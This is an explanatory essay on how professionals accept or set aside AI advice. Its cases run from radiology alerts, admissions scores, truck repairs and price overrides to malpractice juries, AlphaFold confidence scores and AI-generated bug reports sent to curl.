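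| Quarter of radiologists | Alerts they looked at | Flags they agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Looked least | 8% | 81% |
| Second | 18% | 88% |
| Third | 26% | 91% |
| Looked most | 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who looked least were bypassing the alerts, while those who looked most were vetting them and finding reasons to reject some. This is plausible, but a radiologist who already doubts an alert also has more reason to look at it. The table compares radiologists' averages, so it doesn't show what happened after anyone looked at a particular alert. The system also recorded every look as lasting one minute, so its records don't distinguish a glance from a careful check.

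### What the follow-up scans can settle

When a radiologist and the AI disagree about a scan, a second scan might show which was right. Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that the radiologist and the AI disagreed on the first scan for only 74 of those 1,375.

In 26 of the 74 patients, the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag. On the second scan, both the radiologist and the AI found a clot in 8 of these patients, and neither did in 17. In the other 48, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. On the second scan, both found a clot in 7 of these patients, only the radiologist did in 15, and neither did in 26.

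The 26 patients whose clots had disappeared may have been diagnosed correctly originally, because diagnosed clots are normally treated and may have gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot at first, both found one again only 36% of the time. A clear second scan is therefore weak evidence that the radiologist was wrong to override the AI. For the 8 patients with rejected flags who later had an agreed clot, the AI may have been right from the start, or a new clot may have formed in the meantime.

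About 95% of the patients whose flags the radiologist had rejected had no second scan within 30 days, so it is unknown how many of them had clots. The patients who returned were also unusual, since doctors rarely repeat a scan on someone who is recovering well. The later scans show that some disagreements persist, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for either the radiologists or the AI.

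### Testing whether a score changes the decision

The lung scan data don't show whether the AI changed radiologists' minds. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of influence in a working system at a selective US university that used AI to help admissions officers review applications.

The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. They trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two, and each scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, so when the models disagreed, chance determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower score.

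Officers admitted applicants with high scores far more often than those with low ones, probably mostly because the models had learned to predict what officers would decide anyway. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The result doesn't rule out a meaningful effect, because the uncertainty range runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the admission rate for these applicants. The scores were also meant to help officers decide where to direct their attention, not whom to admit. The method's great advantage is that it works for decisions with no correct answer, such as admissions. A hospital could use it too, if it had two equally accurate models that often disagreed.

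### Alert fatigue

Doctors were ignoring computer alerts long before hospitals adopted modern AI. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alerts become less responsive to them.

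Ancker and colleagues examined about 1.6 million alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. Some were reminders to offer care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening, and others warned of drug interactions or allergies. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug warnings a year. Clinicians accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

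The researchers tested two explanations. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they received more of them, especially uninformative ones. If they had become desensitised, they should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less. The results supported overload. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any of them, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient went with a 10% drop. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. (An earlier study did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial.)

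These comparisons are between clinicians, so something else about those who received many alerts could explain part of the difference. Some overrides were also correct. A repeated warning about a drug combination that the doctor has already considered adds no information and should get no weight. But a doctor who dismisses hundreds of useless warnings may also dismiss the rare important one.

More recent research suggests that the problem persists. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies reported mainly negative effects of alerts, and that staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

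By comparison, the radiologists rejected few clot flags, about 16%. The AI flagged only one scan in nine, and each flag concerned the question the radiologist was already trying to answer.

### Doctors who stopped opening an accurate tool

Some tools give advice only when a doctor opens them, which avoids unwanted interruptions but makes the advice easy to skip. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Nature Medicine trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several large language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

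The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% with each hour of a shift. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue during shifts. But doctors presumably started new shifts throughout the four weeks, so tiredness within a shift can't easily explain why use was lower at the end of the study than at the start. Doctors may have lost interest as the novelty wore off, or decided that the tool wasn't worth the time.

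That conclusion might have been reasonable. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and although consultations were about nine minutes shorter with the tool, the difference could have been due to chance. Doctors also remained more willing to use it for some tasks, particularly radiology consultations. An appropriate recommendation has little value if the doctor would have done the same without it, and the reviewers' ratings don't show how often that happened. The low rate of use is therefore not clear evidence of under-reliance.

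### Truck technicians who ignored most alerts

Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied truck repairs, which allowed them to estimate the monetary value of good and bad decisions. A US consumer-goods company introduced an AI tool in 2020 that warned technicians when an engine was likely to fail. The study covers about 700 of the company's heavy trucks. The tool used only sensor readings and fault codes that technicians could already see. But each truck produced about 4,000 readings a day, and a technician looked after 30 to 60 trucks, so the tool could still draw attention to patterns that nobody had noticed.

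When a truck had a high-severity alert, technicians repaired its engine in the same week only 36.6% of the time. This low rate may not reflect severe under-reliance, because breakdowns are rare. About 1.5% of trucks broke down in a given week. The tool issued high-severity alerts in 21.4% of the weeks with a breakdown and 2.3% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 9. An alert therefore raised the chance of a breakdown from 1.5% to about 12%, or somewhat more if repairs prevented some of the predicted breakdowns.

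Harris and Yellen estimate that, on average, a repair was worthwhile only if the risk was above about 11.5%. An alert brought a typical truck to roughly that threshold, so a technician who was short of parts or had a full workshop could reasonably decline. A low rate of compliance doesn't have to mean that technicians disbelieved the alerts, just as the doctor who requires a high probability before recommending surgery may still trust the AI.

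The numbers of repairs and breakdowns did not change significantly after the tool arrived, but the pandemic had made repairs more expensive in the meantime. To separate the tool's effect from that of higher costs, Harris and Yellen built a model in which a technician repairs a truck when the perceived risk of a breakdown is high enough to justify the cost. They inferred the perceived risks and the costs from the technicians' decisions, then compared the perceived risks with actual breakdowns. Because of the selective labels problem, they made this comparison only for trucks that technicians had not repaired.

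The technicians' judgement had improved. When one truck broke down and another didn't, they had perceived the first as riskier 60% of the time before the tool arrived and 70% of the time afterwards. A statistical model with access to all the data ranked such pairs correctly 78% of the time. In a simulation with repair costs held at their earlier level, the tool reduced wrong decisions from 4.3% of truck-weeks to 1.5%. If a breakdown cost $5,000, the tool saved $240 per truck per year, about 85% of what a technician who knew every truck's true risk could have saved.

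All of this saving came from avoiding unnecessary repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. The company had bought the tool to identify trucks at risk of breaking down, but it proved more useful for showing which ones could wait for repairs. A log of ignored alerts would not show this benefit, which arose mostly when the tool gave no alert.

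The savings come from a simulation, and the company had no comparable group of technicians working without the tool at the same time. The method also assumes technicians knew little about a truck's risk beyond the recorded data. That assumption is more plausible for an engine full of sensors than for a patient, but an experienced mechanic can still notice things the sensors don't record.

### Blocking human price changes at random

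The most direct way to find out whether overrides help is to block some at random and compare the results. This would be hard to justify in a hospital, but an online shop can do it with prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a European fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked.

An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can override it with a lower price. They may know about a new trend the algorithm has missed, but they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can adapt to local demand. Managers' prices accounted for about 7% of all daily prices and 15% of revenue.

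For each proposed override, the researchers used the company's forecasts to predict how the profit margin at the manager's price would compare with the margin at the algorithm's price, and they ranked the overrides by the result. The first experiment lasted 15 days, covered about 33,000 products and included only overrides in the less promising half of the ranking. The researchers blocked a random selection of these without telling the managers. In the second experiment, which lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products, they blocked overrides regardless of ranking. The table shows how blocking changed the results for products that managers wanted to reprice.

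| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: less promising half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: less promising half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: more promising half | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure is so large partly because these products earned little at the managers' prices, and one group of them made a loss. In the second experiment, the more promising overrides raised profit substantially, so Zalando would have been mistaken to stop managers from changing prices on the basis of the first experiment alone. The managers evidently knew something useful, but they also overrode the algorithm in many cases where its price was as good or better.

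The company's own forecasts could distinguish the better overrides from the worse ones in advance, which suggests that it could accept the better ones and block or question the others. The case for blocking the worse half is less certain than it appears from the first experiment, because the gain in the second was small enough to be due to chance. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount, since a lower price that reduces profit now may clear stock that the company would otherwise have to sell even more cheaply at the end of the season.

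## The reasons professionals give for setting advice aside

Logs rarely record why an expert overrode the AI. Researchers can watch experts at work and ask them for their reasons, but people may misjudge their own motives or keep embarrassing ones to themselves. Researchers can also use experiments to test some of the reasons people give and look for others they don't mention.

### Three departments in one hospital

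Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe how 40 radiologists used AI at a large US teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing them, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool:

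| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main evidence** | CT scan made up of many thin slices | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
| **What the AI showed** | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspected cancers | An age in years and months, rated normal or abnormal |
| **What radiologists did with it** | Regularly changed their diagnosis | Mostly ignored it | Rarely changed their estimate |

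(Nodules are small round spots that may be cancerous. Bone age is a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone.)

All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed. The lung and breast tools usually marked areas that the radiologist had passed over.

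These disagreements made the radiologists less sure of themselves. One breast radiologist couldn't see why the AI had marked some specks of calcium and not others that looked identical. A bone-age radiologist wondered whether the algorithm was wrong or whether she had been misreading bone ages. Radiologists can ask a colleague to explain a disagreement, but they had no way to find out what the AI's results were based on.

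The lung radiologists dealt with this by investigating each mark. They zoomed in on the marked spot and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continued from slice to slice was probably a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly could be a nodule. They also adjusted the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist examined three marked areas he had missed, then added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third. Another rejected two marks after recognising them as normal pieces of bone.

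None of this revealed how the AI had reached its result. The radiologists were checking whether the result was right, which Fok and Weld list as one of the grounds for reliance. Checking took extra time, though Lebovitz and colleagues didn't measure how much. One lung radiologist said, "It's worth the extra time in my mind." When the AI failed to load one afternoon, another messaged and then phoned a technician, and worked on a different case while she waited for the result.

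The breast radiologists evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them as false alarms, much as other doctors dismiss familiar computer alerts. One said of the AI's results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The bone-age radiologists tried to understand the AI's answers but had little to investigate. In one case, a radiologist estimated that a boy's bone age was between 8 and 9, while the AI's estimate was closer to 10. She looked again at the same X-ray and textbook pictures, learned nothing new and kept her estimate.

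### Why only one department used the results

Opacity alone can't explain why only the lung department used its tool, because all three tools were about equally opaque. The radiologists' attitudes to AI were also similar in all three departments, and junior and senior staff used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other factors: whether the AI helped with something the radiologists found difficult, how much time they had, and how much they could learn from the images. Three departments are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

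The form of the advice probably mattered too. A circle around a spot on a CT scan is a specific claim that a radiologist can check, but an age of "11 years 8 months" is much harder to check against textbook pictures that are a year apart. One radiologist said she wouldn't know what to answer if somebody asked how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months.

Lebovitz and colleagues report that the breast and bone-age radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection. Under-reliance and over-reliance could therefore have the same cause, since someone who can't check a result has little basis for deciding when to follow it. But in almost all the cases the researchers describe from these departments, radiologists ignored the AI. The experiment in which radiologists followed false BI-RADS categories is better evidence of uncritical acceptance.

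The breast radiologists may also have been right to dismiss most of the marks. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that an AI marks the mammograms of 90% of the women with cancer and 30% of those without it. Only about 1.5% of the marked women would have cancer, and the figure would be even lower among those whose mammograms a radiologist had already judged normal. Quick dismissal would then nearly always be correct, although the rare mistake could be fatal. The researchers had no long-term health records to check the radiologists' decisions against.

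Ignoring the bone-age tool may have made little difference to patients. In published tests, it had agreed with radiologists more than 95% of the time about whether a child's bone age was normal. Many of the disagreements at the hospital could therefore have been differences of a few months that didn't change whether the bone age was considered normal.

The tools date from 2019 or earlier, and the study covers one well-resourced hospital. A newer tool with fewer false alarms would give breast radiologists more reason to investigate its marks. Bone-age radiologists might have the same difficulty even with a more accurate tool, because they would still have only one X-ray to check its answer against.

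### Trying to explain a surprising suggestion

Whether someone investigates advice also depends on how sure they are of their own approach. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) tested this with number puzzles. For their first experiment, they recruited 193 employed graduates online. Each solved four puzzles by finding the missing numbers in a sequence.

The first two puzzles taught participants to expect numbers that kept rising. After the third, the researchers told a random half that their answer was right and the rest that theirs was wrong, regardless of what they had written. The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, ?, 28, ?. A natural answer is 20 and 36, which adds eight each time. About half of the participants saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI with 70% accuracy, to fill the gaps with 40 and 36. The researchers considered this a valid answer, but it broke the rising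 pattern.

People who had just been told they were right were much more likely to reject the suggestion with little thought, with 5.5 times the odds of those who had been told they were wrong. Being told they were wrong tripled the odds that people would accept it. But few people who accepted it understood it. Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion, about a quarter accepted it without being able to explain it, and only three accepted it with an explanation. (Another 39 people chose not to look at the suggestion, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.)

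In a second experiment, 50 students solved the same puzzles while thinking aloud. Those who had been told they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Of the eleven students who accepted the AI's answer, seven had spent all their remaining time trying to explain it instead of looking for their own. One said, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution."

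This can lead to mistakes when the AI is wrong. In a third experiment, the researchers told all 163 participants that their third answer was wrong. About 90% of those who had no AI suggestion solved the last puzzle, but only 65% did when the AI suggested numbers that fitted no pattern.

Effort therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use advice well. The lung radiologists could compare a mark with neighbouring slices and older scans, which might show that the mark was wrong. The puzzle solvers had only five numbers, and someone determined to justify an answer may find a pattern in them or assume one exists. The participants were not specialists, and an expert with years of successful practice might be less shaken by one piece of bad news. But the experiments suggest that an expert who has just made a mistake may be more open to both good and bad advice.

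### Acting on a correct tip

Programmers often give practical reasons for being dissatisfied with AI. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of developers said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about solutions that were almost right. For a 2024 paper, Jenny Liang, Chenyang Yang and Brad Myers surveyed 410 developers. The developers' main reasons for not using AI assistants were that the code didn't meet their requirements and that they had trouble getting the tool to produce what they wanted.

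Newer models may have removed some of these problems, and developers can misjudge how much AI slows down or speeds up their work, as METR's trial showed. But the complaints suggest that even when a suggestion is sound and the person is willing to follow it, fitting it into the rest of their work can be difficult. Studies of yes-or-no advice don't capture this difficulty.

In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri examined this difficulty using data from an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which 1,011 online workers managed a virtual kitchen. They had to prepare four burgers in as few time steps as possible by assigning the chopping, cooking and plating to virtual staff. After two rounds, the chef, who was the fastest of the staff, left, leaving only a sous-chef and a server.

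An algorithm analysed earlier games and produced the tip "Server should cook twice". This seemed wrong, because the server took 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef took eight. Depending on the round, only 24% to 48% of those who received the tip followed it. Of those given a less effective tip from previous players, that the server should cook once, 83% to 88% followed it. In the final round, 19% of people with the algorithm's tip finished in 34 steps, the best possible result, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

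Lee and Sinchaisri analysed what 247 recipients of the algorithm's tip wrote about it. Many had thought it made no sense. Others had tried to follow it but couldn't work out how to arrange the remaining tasks. A few didn't understand it or lost count of how often the server had cooked. One participant worried that experimenting would cost them a bonus.

Some participants gave up on the tip after a bad result. One tried it in the first round after the chef left, needed 41 steps and decided it was bad advice. They took 38 steps in each of the remaining rounds. Another ignored the tip for two rounds and took 38 steps each time, then tried it and finished in 34. Having the server cook twice, as the tip advised, was evidently not enough unless the player also organised the other tasks well. The first player therefore judged the tip on a single result that was only weak evidence against it.

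In some rounds, a log would show both players rejecting the advice, although one doubted it from the start and the other had tried to follow it and failed. Telling people how accurate the algorithm is might help those who doubt the advice, but not those who can't make it work. Specialists know their work far better than these players knew the kitchen, but they may also have to rearrange more of it to follow advice.

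### Being seen to rely on AI

People don't always know why they made a choice. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A radiologist who says a tool is a waste of time may similarly be influenced by something else, such as how colleagues would view someone who depended on it.

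*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested whether such worries affect behaviour. In this online experiment, 220 participants classified 50 blurred images of things such as a bear or a bicycle. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. They could earn a bonus only for accuracy, and all had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won it. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to review how often they had followed the AI.

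When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who expected a review switched about 72% of the time, compared with 79% for those who expected none. The participants who expected a review also had lower final accuracy (78.2%, compared with 80.9%). For every five recommendations they turned down because of the review, they lost about three correct answers. They seem to have been partly aware of the problem, because fewer of them strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38, compared with 55 in the other group).

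Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, reports a similar experiment in a real job. Almog hired 450 US freelancers with data-labelling experience for a paid image-classification task. An HR specialist would rate them, and the ratings would help decide which 30% were offered more work at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

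Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their use of AI was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though they all knew the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good track records made no difference.

The workers mainly feared that using AI would make them seem to lack confidence in their judgement. Almog let them choose a quality to highlight in their public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also mention their AI use.

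This fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and paid them according to the future accuracy of the person they were paired with. They penalised a worker slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three times than for getting one answer wrong. Doctors may judge each other similarly. In an experiment Almog cites, physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

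Image concerns probably explain only a small part of under-reliance. In the online experiment, people who expected no review still rejected 21% of the recommendations that differed from their own answers. Image concerns could have a larger effect on professionals, whose reputations depend on their judgement, but neither experiment included any.

### Which way liability pushes

Doctors may also worry about lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following AI advice, especially when it departs from standard care. But experiments with mock jurors mostly suggest that rejecting the advice is riskier.

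*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The main study behind this claim appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table shows some of the results for the brain bleed.

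| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

A radiologist who rejected a correct AI finding fared much worse with jurors than one who agreed with an incorrect finding. When the AI had found the problem, fewer jurors sided with the patient if they knew the AI's error rate. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks jurors may otherwise assume AI is always right.

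A radiologist who wanted to avoid lawsuits would have good reason to accept the AI's positive findings, even doubtful ones. A false alarm usually leads to further tests, which cost money and cause anxiety but are less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed bleed. So fear of liability is a poor explanation for rejecting an AI's positive findings. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest, it could help explain why radiologists accepted more flags for blood clots over time.

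Advice about treatment is more complicated, because a doctor can face criticism for ignoring the AI or for departing from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge such cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than the public's.

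Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended one of the doses, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German doctors |
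|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, all three groups rated the doctor higher on average if the AI had recommended that dose, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Each group gave its lowest ratings to doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they followed or rejected its advice. The law may therefore discourage doctors from rejecting conventional AI advice but leave them fairly free to accept or reject unconventional advice.

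These participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court. More importantly, the experiments measured how people judge doctors, not how doctors respond to legal risk. A doctor who wrongly believes that courts punish anyone who follows an AI might still reject its advice.

A radiologist may be able to reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI by reading the scan before seeing its result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The second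 reading takes time, and the breast radiologists with less than three minutes per patient had little to spare.

Concern about image can push a doctor to reject an AI's advice, while fear of lawsuits can push the same doctor to accept it. A department head who sees that a radiologist accepts 99% of an AI's findings may doubt that the radiologist is exercising any judgement. But if one of the rejected findings turns out to be a tumour, the patient's lawyer will focus on that decision, however good the radiologist's other overrides were.

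## Cases from protein science, software security, weather forecasting and mathematics

A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can often check it only against the same scan. Experts in other fields may have a published confidence score, a test they can run or a long record of how accurate past predictions were. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check every step of a result. These aids differ in how much doubt they remove and how much of the expert's time they take.

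### AlphaFold's two measures of confidence

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and it folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the order of the residues. The networks are opaque, but each prediction comes with two estimates of its accuracy.

The first is pLDDT, a score from 0 to 100 for each residue. It is AlphaFold's estimate of how the prediction would score on a test of local accuracy. The test takes the distances between a residue and everything within 15 ångströms of it (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and atoms are one to a few ångströms across). It finds the share of these that match the true structure to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averages the four shares. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the public database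 of predictions, classes scores above 90 as very high, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low.

These scores are well calibrated on average. In their 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2, John Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with the true accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains. When a chain's average score was 80, the prediction's accuracy was typically about 79. The correlation was 0.76, so the score accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy.

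The second measure, predicted aligned error (PAE), estimates the error in the relative position of two residues. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected error in the position of residue X, in ångströms, if one lined up the predicted and true structures at residue Y. It matters most for proteins made of several compact parts, called domains. According to UCSF RBVI's *AlphaFold Error Estimates*, values run from 0 to 35, and values below 5 between residues in different domains indicate confidence in how the domains sit relative to each other.

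A prediction can have excellent pLDDT scores and still get the protein's overall shape badly wrong. Suppose two rigid domains meet at a flexible joint, and the prediction has one of them turned 30 degrees too far. An atom in that domain 50 ångströms from the joint is about 26 ångströms from its true position. But the distances within each domain are correct, so nearly every residue could still correctly score above 90.

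The published prediction for MDC1, a human protein that helps cells respond to DNA damage, could be misread this way. It shows two well-predicted domains close together, but the PAE between them is so high that their relative placement is essentially random. A biologist who missed this might conclude that the domains touch or work as a unit. Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of protein structures, describes another protein in which AlphaFold predicts the structure of a domain at one end well but can't place it relative to the rest. The mistake is easier to make because programs usually colour the three-dimensional model by pLDDT and show PAE in a separate chart, so a misplaced domain can appear in the colour for high confidence. These examples don't show how often biologists are misled.

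Low PAE does not guarantee an accurate prediction either. In 2024, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 maps from X-ray crystallography, an experimental method that shows where a protein's atoms are. Many predictions matched the maps very closely, but even some with very high confidence had distorted shapes, wrongly oriented domains or misplaced details. The median difference between prediction and experiment was 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. Some differences may not be prediction errors, because proteins move and can change shape when another molecule binds to them.

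Crystallographers can use the predictions without trusting them, because they can check them against X-ray data. They commonly cut away the low-scoring residues, use PAE to split the rest into domains, and fit each domain separately to the data. If the prediction for a domain is badly wrong, it won't fit. In 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues tested an automated version of this method on data for 215 structures. In 87% of cases, it produced a model with at least half of the protein's backbone within 2 ångströms of the published structure. Someone designing a drug without experimental data can't make this check, and an error of 1 or 2 ångströms can matter a great deal in the pocket where the drug is supposed to bind.

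### Bug reports that take an hour to check

Software maintainers can also test the claims they receive, but they have to do the testing themselves. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg handles reports of security flaws in curl, a free data-transfer program used in billions of devices. For several years the project paid rewards for reports of genuine flaws. Language models then made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist.

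Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. The team could not easily tell from the reports which to read first. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, quotes a remark that every report is labelled "critical". If senders use that label for true and false reports alike, readers cannot use it to tell them apart.

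Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, that worked for three or four reports before senders stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day, and shaming them in public helped only somewhat. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026, bringing the year's total to 20. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that the rewards had encouraged people to invent problems, but that valid reports were still welcome.

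When most reports are false, finding the few true ones may not be worth the time. If 5 of 100 reports are real and every report takes an hour to check, the team spends 20 hours for each real flaw it finds. If three people have to check each report, that rises to 60 hours of work. The table compares checking every report with some alternatives, assuming one person per report.

| | Hours spent | Real flaws found | Hours per real flaw |
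|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 100 reports | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Skim each for six minutes, then check the plausible ones | 33 | 4 | 8.25 |
| Each report includes a test that takes six minutes to run | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Half of the reports are real, at an hour each | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The second row shows the result if skimming removes 80% of the false reports and one of the five real ones. Skimming then saves 67 hours but leaves a real flaw in the program, which may be sensible for a volunteer but bad for the program's users. The time spent per flaw is the same in the last two rows, so a sender who makes reports ten times quicker to check reduces it as much as one who makes them ten times more likely to be right.

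Someone who ignores a true report may have underestimated the chance that it was true, or may have estimated it correctly but had no time to check. A maintainer with 40 hours to spare could pick 40 of the 100 reports at random and leave 60 unread. About three real flaws would be among the 60, although the maintainer didn't disbelieve any of them. A better track record for the sender would correct mistaken distrust, but it wouldn't give the maintainer more time.

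According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, so a general distrust of AI doesn't seem to have been the problem at curl. The team had good reason to doubt an unknown sender hoping for a reward, whether or not that sender admitted to using AI.

### Thousands of reported flaws and 217 fixes

Open-source maintainers have fixed few of the security flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, although reports from a known sender with a capable model should be easier to act on. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model for finding security flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source maintainers itself and keeps a public ledger of them (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet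 Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the total.

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings are true positives. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions that figure and points out that curl decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The two figures may measure different things, because a report can describe a real bug that nobody could use for an attack. Even if only 15 of the 34 reports described genuine vulnerabilities, curl would find one every 2.3 hours if each report took an hour to check, compared with one every 20 hours in the earlier example.

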